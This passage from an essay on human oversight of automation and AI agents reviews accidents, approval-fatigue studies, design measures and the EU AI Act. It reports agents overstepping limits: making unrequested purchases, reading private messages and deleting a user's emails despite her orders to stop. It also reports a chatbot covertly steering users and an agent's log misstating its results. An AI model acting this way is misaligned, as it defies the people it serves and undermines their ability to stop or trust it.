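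Automation may still leave a plant no more dangerous overall, since operators who handle one failure a year badly may do less damage than operators who make small mistakes every week. But the operators Bainbridge described cared about keeping their skills. At one automated plant, managers had to stay through the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual.

### Fading attention, mode confusion and slow takeovers

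In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer step around a blank dial and report its occasional double steps. They missed more of them after the first half-hour. Citing his work, Bainbridge concluded that even a highly motivated person can't effectively watch a display on which very little happens for much longer than half an hour. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

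A supervisor can also pay attention and still be wrong about which state the system is in, an error called mode confusion. In January 1992 an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter hit a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. Its pilots set the descent with a knob whose number could mean either an angle or a vertical speed, depending on the mode. French investigators considered it likely that the crew wanted a descent of 3.3 degrees, or roughly 800 feet a minute, but the autopilot was in vertical speed mode and descended at 3,300 feet a minute. The display would have read "-3.3" in one mode and "-33" in the other. Smart glasses could cause the same confusion if a pinch meant "show me more" on one screen and "buy" on the next.

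Once a supervisor knows that she has to act, she still needs time. Driving researchers measure this time by having a simulated car drive itself and then signal the driver to take over. At 120 km/h, a car covers 100 metres in 3 seconds and 333 metres in 10.

*Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over from the automation. The averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Many of these experiments staged emergencies, and drivers take longer when nothing forces them to hurry. In Eriksson and Stanton's *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), 26 drivers took over without an emergency. They typically took about 4.5 seconds if they had been watching the road and 6 if they had been reading, but the slowest took 25.7.

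| What the time covers | Time | Distance at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Average takeover in the 129 studies | 2.7 s | 90 m |
| Typical takeover after reading, without an emergency | 6 s | 200 m |
| Slowest takeover in the same experiment | 25.7 s | 857 m |
| Until steering was steady again, in another experiment | 35–40 s | 1.2–1.3 km |

The last row comes from Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), who found that drivers had their hands on the wheel long before they were steering normally. A quick takeover isn't necessarily a good one. When Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) gave drivers five seconds' warning instead of seven, the drivers decided sooner but drove worse.

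These experiments mostly measure how people respond to a request to take over. If the automation fails without issuing one, the driver first has to notice the failure, and there is no upper limit on how long that takes.

### Three accidents

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry (2004), the battery's display showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading for the battery. The Patriot's software had classified the jet as one because its flight path met criteria broad enough to cover many such missiles. The symbol on the display didn't show how weak that evidence was, and the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

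The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed. But their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. The jet's identification signal had probably failed, and the battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. A display showing a confidence level might have made the crew hesitate, though a crew trained to fire early might not have used it. Less than two weeks later, another Patriot shot down a US Navy jet and killed its pilot.

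On the Boeing 737 MAX, software called MCAS could act on its own while the pilots were flying by hand, tilting the horizontal tail to push the nose down. It relied on one of the aircraft's two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. The pilots felt the control column shake and saw warnings that their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. They got no warning that the two angle sensors disagreed, because that alert worked only on aircraft with an optional display. Boeing had left MCAS out of the flight manual, so the pilots couldn't have used the manual to identify it. The captain countered the software more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed, killing 189 people.

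Indonesia's transport safety committee (2019) also found that a repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor and that Lion Air's mechanics had installed it without a documented test. The crew of the previous flight had met the same fault and switched off the electric trim, but didn't record this in their report. Boeing had assumed that pilots would react within seconds, but a US congressional investigation (2020) found that one of the company's own test pilots had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator.

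Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed five months later, even though its crew knew about the software. They used the cutout switches, as Boeing had instructed after the first crash, but then couldn't turn the manual trim wheel at the speed they were flying, which left them without a workable way to correct the aircraft. All 157 people on board died. A better display could have helped provide the information that pilots lacked in the first crash, but the more basic mistake was to give so much power to software that relied on one sensor.

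The interface had the smallest role in the death of Elaine Herzberg. An Uber test car hit her in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report (2019) shows that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, more than 100 metres away. Its software kept changing her classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and discarded her earlier positions at each change, so it didn't predict that she would cross the car's path. The car didn't show the safety driver any of this. When the software finally recognised the emergency, it waited a second before acting, a delay that Uber's engineers had added to avoid braking for false alarms. It sounded a warning 0.2 seconds before the impact.

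The driver could have seen the road without a display, but she had been looking down at a phone for most of the last six seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor safety culture. The company had stopped putting a second employee in each car, which in effect left one person with the monitoring task that Bainbridge had called impossible 35 years earlier. It also did little to check whether drivers were watching, and had disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking during automated driving.

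### Do people lose the skill?

In August 2025, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues published *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a study of how doctors accustomed to AI perform without it. Four Polish centres had introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 afterwards.

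A fall of six percentage points is large for three months, but the study didn't randomly assign doctors to work with AI, and it had no comparison centres that never introduced it. The patients differed between the two periods, and so did the workload, with 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those done with AI. Even with AI, doctors in that period found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the first. They may have lost skill that the AI only partly replaced, or they may have been busier or seen healthier patients. A trial that assigned doctors to work with or without AI for months, then tested them all without it, could distinguish between these explanations.

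Research on pilots suggests that some skills fade faster than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and hand control were mostly intact, even though they said they rarely practised them. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next, and recognising instrument failures. This fits Bainbridge's worry about losing knowledge better than her worry about losing manual skill. It is also a concern for people who supervise AI agents, since most of their job is noticing and diagnosing mistakes.

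### Approving what an agent does

Anthropic's Claude Code is a coding agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. By default, it originally asked permission before potentially risky steps. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these prompts. The high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless, because nearly all the commands may have been harmless.

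Better evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replaced one prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Testers in a practice environment had nothing of their own to lose, so developers may be more careful with real projects. The low stakes don't explain the decline, since they were the same throughout, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the fastest to click. Anthropic was also arguing for its own feature, an automated check that replaces most prompts. The check blocked 89% of the same commands and missed six of the 143 that people caught.

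People examine plans more closely than individual permission requests. Claude Code users rejected 39% of proposed plans and 3% of individual permission requests. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) likewise found that developers start overseeing an agent while they configure it and plan the work. Judging oversight by how often developers approve requests without reading them therefore underestimates how much they check.

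Reading an approval prompt doesn't always help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that missing or ineffective user review contributed to 105. In 80 the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. Because the analysis covers only reported problems, it can't show how often approval prevents them.

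Many users switch the prompts off. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. In an earlier study by the company, new users let the agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions (The Decoder, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*), and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions (Resilient Cyber, *The Human in the Loop Illusion*). But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often (Digital Watch, *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*). They may have sensibly switched from approving every step to stepping in when something looks wrong. The change could also be less deliberate, since *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may come from fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

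People outside the software industry have similar trouble. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 of them supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action allowed 96 of 238 requests for these seven, or 40%. Thirty of those approvals were for a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people might welcome. Without that action, the figure drops to 32%.

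Another group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Of their 140 rules, 114 required the agent to ask, although "never" was also an option. When the agent asked, they approved 67% of the actions that went too far. Yan assigned some of this group separately from the others, so the comparison isn't fully randomized. Participants reported feeling highly in control with every design, including the one that blocked the fewest unrequested actions.

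Sometimes a person refuses an automated system's action too late to prevent it. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. Because the researcher noticed the mistake and tried to intervene, this was a loss of control rather than overreliance.

### When the work looks finished

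Some errors appear only in the finished work. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, including Pattie Maes, who had argued for software agents in the 1997 debate, studied such errors. Thirty-six people each completed six small programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the basic automatic checks didn't reveal. Participants knew that passing these checks didn't guarantee correct code, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 defects. In 79% of the cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

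Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into making the repair. The successful participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. A company that judged oversight by counting clicks and keystrokes might therefore reward the wrong people.

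An obvious failure made people more alert, but apparently not for long. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the task right after one where the checks had failed, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

Advanced programmers also fixed more of the hidden defects than beginners did (57% against 17%), while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) claims that long use of agents erodes the abilities people need to oversee them. One interviewee told Dissanayake and colleagues that "my coding skills are getting rusty". If this loss of skill is common, people will catch fewer errors as they delegate more. The experiment doesn't show this, because it compared people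 with different skills and didn't follow anyone as their skills declined.

### Supervising several agents at once

People often start a second agent because they are waiting for the first. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who regularly ran agents in parallel, most commonly in three sessions at a time. The developers sometimes didn't notice that an agent had stalled or needed an answer, and lost track of which session was doing what.

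A rule of thumb from research on robot teams gives the number of agents that one person can keep busy:

$$N = 1 + \frac{T_{\text{work}}}{T_{\text{check}}}$$

Here $T_{\text{work}}$ is how long an agent works before it needs attention, and $T_{\text{check}}$ is how long the person then spends on it. If an agent works for 12 minutes and a check takes 6, one person can supervise three agents. If each check takes 3 minutes, they can supervise five. The easiest way to run more agents is therefore to spend less time checking each one. The extra output is visible immediately, but the missed errors are not.

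Long and colleagues gave 16 developers a tool with a planning screen, a log and a dashboard of what each agent was doing. The developers completed tasks at a 63% higher rate and supervised one more agent on average at the busiest moment. But they didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. The dashboard showed them which agent needed attention, but they still had to find out what was wrong with its work.

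In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had 12 people run three tasks at once with an agent that uses a web browser. Among attempts that didn't run out of time or hit technical problems, the result was wrong in one of nine attempts to put a pizza in a shopping cart, five of ten attempts to collect recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to compare aquarium ticket prices. In the failed pizza attempt, the participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the cart, although the browser showed only two. Nobody did the tasks one at a time, so the study can't show how many of these errors came from divided attention.

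In a survey of 1,488 US workers, people who supervised several agents or used several AI tools were most at risk of mental exhaustion, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026). Exhausted workers made 11% more minor errors and 39% more major ones, according to UNLEASH (2026). However, people with demanding jobs may both use more AI and make more mistakes for other reasons.

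Agents can also catch errors that their supervisor misses. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person worked with a lead agent and several subordinate agents in three experiments. The person detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the subordinate agents' errors, while agents found many of the others. When the person said that no data existed yet, the lead agent corrected them by pointing to files on the disk. The person was most useful for judging whether results made physical sense, which couldn't be determined from the agents' logs and code.

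Missed errors in experiments don't necessarily mean worse results at work. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that agents' code in popular software projects needed no more follow-up work per line than human code. But people had reviewed much of that code before accepting it, and the study warns that reviewers' attention is becoming the bottleneck.

A system's accuracy doesn't show how much attention it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people reviewed 39.2% of one system's work but 29.6% of the other's, presumably because it was easier to tell which of the second system's answers needed checking.

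## Design measures that bring back checking and control

Nobody can review everything an AI system does, so designers look for ways to make people check the cases that need it. Some designs make people think before they see the system's answer. Others withhold the answer, or add a step before an action that is hard to reverse. All of these designs take time or effort, and some also lead people to reject good advice.

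### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing is a design that makes people think before they can accept a machine's answer. The term comes from medicine, where it means deliberately switching to careful reasoning in situations where intuition tends to mislead. Training clinicians to do this has had mixed results, according to *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*. In one randomized trial, mental health professionals who had learned about errors of intuition made fewer mistakes on written cases, but in another study, training medical students made no difference.

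In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested interfaces designed to force people to think before accepting an AI's suggestion. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions that were right 75% of the time. In the ordinary designs, the suggestion and its explanation appeared immediately. In the forcing designs, people had to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first and then decide whether to change it.

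| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Rating of the system as complex, from 1 to 5 | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Forcing helped people avoid the AI's mistakes, but they still made far more of them than people who had no AI. On the full decision, which included choosing the best replacement, the share of wrong advice that people followed fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

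Overall accuracy hardly changed either. Since the AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals, we can roughly estimate that people found the right ingredient in 72% of the other meals with the ordinary designs and 67% with forcing. This suggests that forcing helped people catch mistakes but also led them to reject some good advice.

People caught mistakes best with the designs they liked and trusted least. One reason is probably that they had to make the extra effort on every decision but benefited only when the AI was wrong. Each set of 12 scored meals contained three wrong suggestions, so the waiting design added an average of two minutes of waiting per wrong suggestion. If it worked as well as the forcing designs did on average, it took about 12 minutes of waiting to stop someone from following one wrong suggestion. If only 5% of suggestions were wrong, it would take about an hour, which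 is about three times as long as the woman with the glasses would need to return a lamp.

People may also dislike forcing partly because it works, since someone who catches a mistake has good reason to trust the system less. Average ratings of trust and preference were only slightly lower with forcing, and the differences weren't significant. The drop was clearer among people with a high need for cognition, who enjoy mental effort. They were also the only group that improved significantly on the full decision. But when the AI picked the wrong ingredient, both groups got better at finding the right one by similar amounts, so forcing also helped people with a lower need for cognition.

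The study found no significant differences between the three forcing designs, but this does not show whether a one-second click works as well as a 30-second wait.

Forcing can also fail. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Vejandla and colleagues in which 373 people made decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies. None of three forcing designs reduced the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. A possible explanation is that more thought helps only if people have something to check the advice against. A photograph of a meal lets them do that because it contains the answer, but nothing in a patient's record proves whether she will become violent.

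### Asking questions about a plan

AI agents often show a plan before they start work. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether forcing makes people review such plans better. In an online experiment, 214 people did five writing tasks, such as summarizing a news article, using a plan and a draft written by GPT-4o. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, such as an irrelevant step, that carried over into the draft.

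Before giving feedback, one group had to work out what the AI had assumed when it chose a particular step. Another group picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and the fourth only clicked "Proceed".

People who answered the assumptions question accepted fewer faulty plans and drafts than those who answered the what-if question. However, neither question nor the combination differed significantly from having no question, although people rated the combination as the most helpful.

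A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, contradicts the raw results. It put the odds of accurate feedback with the assumptions question at 0.45 times the odds with no question. It also reversed the order of all four groups and made the tasks with errors look easier than the tasks without them. The analysis may simply have swapped right and wrong answers, in which case the assumptions question more than doubled the odds of accurate feedback. Unless someone confirms this, the study is better evidence about which question to ask than about whether asking helps.

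Questions about the steps listed in a plan also don't draw attention to a missing step. In one task, the AI's error was leaving out a step. If the glasses planned to find the lamp, compare prices and pay, the wearer could examine every step without noticing that none checked whether the plug fits her sockets.

### Showing evidence without a verdict

A designer can also show only the evidence an AI found and leave out its answer. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind by asking people to judge whether sentences written by the company's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict.

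The fact-checker judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual people without it. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote among several people. The team therefore looked for the best way to help people with these sentences.

| What people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
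|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |
| Two opposing AI arguments | No significant change | No significant change |

Of the nine kinds of help, only the quotations with search results improved people's judgments when the AI was right without making them worse when it was wrong. The study could have missed a small harm, but people's judgments in those cases were, if anything, better. Search results without selected quotations made no difference, so the benefit seems to have come from the selection, which saved people from reading whole pages but left the judgment to them. The quotations were also guaranteed to match the websites word for word, so the AI could choose a misleading passage but couldn't invent one.

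Overall accuracy was highest, at 91.3%, when the AI decided the sentences it was confident about and a majority vote of people who had the quotations decided the rest. It was 89.3% when those people had no help.

With practice, people no longer benefited significantly from the quotations. In a later round, unaided people were right 82.7% of the time on the full set, and adding the AI's verdict and confidence to the quotations now lowered accuracy. Experienced fact-checkers can find good evidence themselves, so they gain little when a machine finds it. But someone buying a lamp through glasses can see the product only if the glasses show it to her.

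People's willingness to think may also matter. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites earlier work in which people with a high need for cognition benefited more from explanations without a recommendation. A wearer who just wants an errand done may prefer a message saying "done" to two photographs.

### Two candidate answers, or a question in parts

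*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study with the same lead researcher, covered a wider range of problems, from science questions to spotting deception. On the 122 test questions where OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was least confident, unaided people answered 28.4% correctly and the model 37.7%.

One group saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose to 38.3%, above the model's own accuracy by the equivalent of less than one question. Most of the improvement came from accepting correct suggestions: accuracy rose 17.4 percentage points where the model was right, and a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. People also tended to settle on the first answer and discount the second, even when it was correct. Glasses that offer a choice between a desk lamp and a floor lamp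 should therefore vary which comes first, or show them side by side.

For another group, the model split each question into about nine parts. People answered the parts where its confidence was low, about a fifth of the total, and the model combined everything into a final answer. This method didn't show the same lopsided pattern. It raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts and 10 points on questions that required a web search. These figures are uncertain because each task type had an average of only about 15 questions.

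Splitting the question gave no improvement on any of the three deception tests. The model had split the topic of each conversation into smaller questions but left out whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously. In one case, people answered questions about gardening advice. A shopping agent could make a similar mistake by asking the wearer about brand, size and price without asking whether she had been talking to it.

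Across all questions, the best mix of human and AI answers was right 69.3% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the model alone. People were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even choosing perfectly which questions to send to people could have added at most 8.9 percentage points.

### Showing the seams

Seamful design shows users some of a system's gaps and limits so that they can take them into account. Matthew Chalmers, a computer scientist at the University of Glasgow, developed it with colleagues from 2003, starting from Weiser's remark about "beautiful seams". In their mobile game *Treasure*, players collected virtual coins around a city, often outside the range of the wireless network, and had to return to it to bank them. Players built their tactics around a map of where the signal was strong, whereas an ordinary app would have hidden the weak signal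 until something failed.

In an AI interface, a seam can be a place where sensing is uncertain or where control passes between person and machine. *Seamful XAI* (Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested a design method with 43 AI practitioners and users, using an AI loan-approval scenario. The exercise helped them anticipate harms and decide which weaknesses to reveal, but the study did not measure whether users caught more mistakes.

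In *Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive UIs for Supporting Trust Calibration in Autonomous Driving* (Helldin, Falkman and colleagues, 2013), 59 people used a simulated self-driving car in snow. Those who saw a display of how well the car could cope trusted the car less than the others did and took over faster when they needed to, but they also spent less time looking at the road. They seem to have partly relied on the display instead of watching the road themselves, which would be dangerous if the display were wrong.

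Smart glasses could show wearers several things that a seamless interface hides. They could outline two objects when the wearer points between them. They could label an image as two minutes old, which would have helped the VisionClaw user who asked about a paper that was no longer in view. They could also play a distinct sound when the agent stops listening and begins a purchase.

A system can show only the uncertainty it can measure. In Xu and colleagues' deception tests, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. A display of that confidence would have looked informative but would not have helped people spot the wrong answers.

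### Friction that depends on the stakes

If every action needs approval, people approve without reading, which testers of Claude Code did more often as a session went on. Designers can require approval only for actions where a mistake would be serious. An approval step is worth adding when the harm it prevents on average outweighs the interruption.

| What the agent is about to do | What a mistake costs | Suitable step |
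|---|---|---|
| Add a lamp to a wish list | A moment to delete it | None |
| Put a lamp in the cart | Nothing until she pays | One check of the whole cart before payment |
| Order a lamp she can return | About 20 minutes | A picture and a price, then a confirmation |
| Buy a non-refundable flight | The fare | She states the date and airport before she sees the agent's choice |

Having the wearer say the day of her flight before the agent buys the ticket is a form of cognitive forcing, and it gives the software an answer to compare with the agent's choice. If the wearer says "Friday" and the agent has picked Thursday, a simple program can stop the purchase even if she doesn't notice the difference.

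The payment service should use fixed facts, such as the amount and the refund terms, to set how much checking a purchase requires. If the model set this instead, the same misunderstanding could lead to both the wrong purchase and the wrong amount of checking. A service that limits the amount of each purchase should also limit daily spending, because ten small orders can cost as much as one large one.

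The timing of a warning can matter more than making people put extra effort into responding to it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 people plan a trip and prepare a presentation with a chatbot that sometimes steered them, for example towards a particular brand. A separate AI monitored the conversation, and a cartoon dog displayed its warnings. People who were warned at the moment of steering followed 53.7% of the steered recommendations, compared with 71.7% for people who got no warning. People who also had to write a reply to the warning followed 63.0%, which wasn't significantly different from either of the other groups. The choices had no real consequences and each group had only 30 people, so the study doesn't prove that requiring a reply made the warning less effective.

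Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite research in which people paid less attention to security warnings as they were repeated, though changing the warnings' appearance slowed the decline. In another study they cite, people disregarded warnings much less when the timing interfered less with their main task. For the jogger who asks her glasses to book a flight, the best moment is probably when she stops at a crossing or gets home. In a third experiment, designs that briefly blocked a risky action made people two to three times as likely to make an informed decision.

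### Preview and undo

A preview shows the result of an action before it happens. For the lamp, the preview could show the product photograph beside the camera's picture of the lamp on the desk, along with the seller, the price and the deadline for cancelling. The product details should come from the shop's order page, because if the model describes the order from memory, the preview can repeat the model's mistake, as the agent's log did with the pizza order. The preview should also leave out reassuring verdicts such as "camera and description match", since a display of agreement made the used-car buyers follow wrong advice more often.

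Many actions can't truly be undone. An email program that offers to "unsend" a message usually just delays sending it by a few seconds. An agent can likewise hold an order for ten minutes, or until the wearer next looks at her phone. Once the shop has sent the item, she can only return it, which takes more time and may cost money.

The delay before an agent acts should depend on when the user is likely to notice a mistake. If she is in conversation for half an hour, a ten-second window is too short for her to cancel. Waiting can also be risky, since a concert ticket may sell out in the meantime. In that case the agent should ask first, because buying without her approval is risky too.

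### A stop control that doesn't depend on recognition

The glasses may fail to recognize "stop" for the same reason they misrecognized the order. A noisy room garbles both, and a slipped wristband misses the gesture for "cancel" as easily as any other. The wearer needs at least one way to stop the system that does not depend on speech or gesture recognition, such as a button on the frame that she can find by touch. Euro NCAP prefers physical controls in cars for similar reasons.

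The stop button should also bypass the model. If a spoken "stop" reaches the agent as another message, the agent has to interpret and obey it, and it may not, as the safety researcher whose agent kept deleting emails found. The button should instead withdraw the agent's permission to pay, send or delete, using software that the agent can't change. If the agent runs on a distant server, the glasses could renew its permission every few seconds, so that losing the connection also pauses the purchase. The drawback is that the agent would stop whenever the wearer briefly lost signal, such as in a train tunnel.

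Speech and gesture can still serve as additional ways to stop, with a much lower threshold than other commands need. Suppose that a wrong order costs 20 minutes and an unnecessary stop costs 10 seconds, and let $p$ be the probability that the wearer meant "stop". Stopping is the better choice when

$$1{,}200\,p > 10\,(1-p), \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > 0.008$$

The glasses should stop even if there is only a 1% chance she meant it. A threshold this low would cause constant false activations if it applied all day, so it should apply only while an order is pending.

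Stopping a machine can itself cause harm. A robot arm that goes limp drops the cup it is holding, and a car that halts in a fast lane may cause a crash. Designers have to decide how each machine should stop safely, and the threshold for triggering a stop has to rise with the harm a false stop can do. People who use gestures because they can't press a button also need a separate way to stop the machine that doesn't depend on gestures, such as a mouth-operated switch.

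### The lamp order, step by step

With these measures, the purchase in the friend's living room could go like this:

1. The woman points and says "buy me one of those". Her finger is between the lamp and a clock, so the glasses outline both and she picks the lamp.
2. The agent finds two likely products, a desk lamp and a floor lamp from the same range. The lens shows both beside the camera's picture, without a recommendation.
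3. She chooses the desk lamp. The glasses display the details from the shop's order page: black, $60, free cancellation until six.
4. She confirms with a gesture that the system rarely confuses with the one for "cancel".
5. The agent holds the order for ten minutes and shows it again when the conversation pauses.
6. If she changes her mind, she presses the button on the frame. The payment service blocks the order, and the lens shows confirmation from the shop's record.

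Choosing and confirming might take ten seconds. That is well worth the time if 5% of orders would be wrong, the figure used earlier, but if only 1% would be, the wearer could reasonably skip the second screen for a cheap lamp. The same checks would take more effort on glasses without a display, because she would have to listen to the details or look at her phone before the delay runs out.

The experiments tested these measures separately, and combining them may bring less than the sum of their benefits. For example, a wearer who knows she has ten minutes to cancel may look less carefully at the pictures.

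### What the law and the standards require

Article 14 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. High-risk systems include those used in hiring, credit scoring and parts of policing, and those that are safety components in certain regulated products. The requirement would probably not cover smart glasses that buy a lamp for their wearer.

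The article's requirements overlap with many of the measures above. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. They must also be able to remain aware that they may be prone to what the article calls "automation bias". For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a street camera, at least two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate confirmation matters because Skitka's students made as many errors in pairs as they did alone.

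These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Several voluntary international standards cover the interface. ISO 9241-110 sets out general principles, including that users should be able to control the interaction and recover from errors. ISO 9241-960 gives guidance on gestures. ISO 13850, for machinery, requires that an emergency stop override all other functions and that resetting it not restart the machine. The reset rule would also suit an AI agent, since releasing a stop button shouldn't send a half-finished order. But a product can follow all these principles without anyone having measured how often its users catch a wrong answer.

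Making people aware of automation bias probably will not protect them much. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments that tested warnings in a made-up medical task. Participants decided whether tissue samples showed a disease by judging which of two colours was more common. An AI helped them with 60 samples but consistently made one type of mistake. They then classified 25 samples alone, which showed whether they had picked up the AI's bias.

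Warning people that the AI was wrong 20% of the time protected them better than telling them it was right 80% of the time. A general warning about errors and bias also made people less likely to adopt the AI's bias. But in the third experiment, people with AI support still made more errors than people who worked alone, despite the warning. The task was easy to do without help, which favoured the people who worked alone. If an AI is much better than its users, people who are warned could still do better with it than without it.

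Other experiments also suggest that awareness has a limited effect. Skitka's students learned about both kinds of error, but this helped them with only one. The doctors in Pakistan scored lower when they were given wrong recommendations, despite their AI training.

In Poonsiriwong and colleagues' experiment, the timely warning made people follow less of the steered advice but didn't significantly increase their reported awareness of the steering. In every group, most people flagged none of it. A regulator who assessed the warning with an awareness questionnaire would have judged it a failure. Vicente and Matute point out that current laws don't define what adequate human supervision requires. One workable test would be to plant wrong outputs among the right ones and count how many of each the overseers reject.
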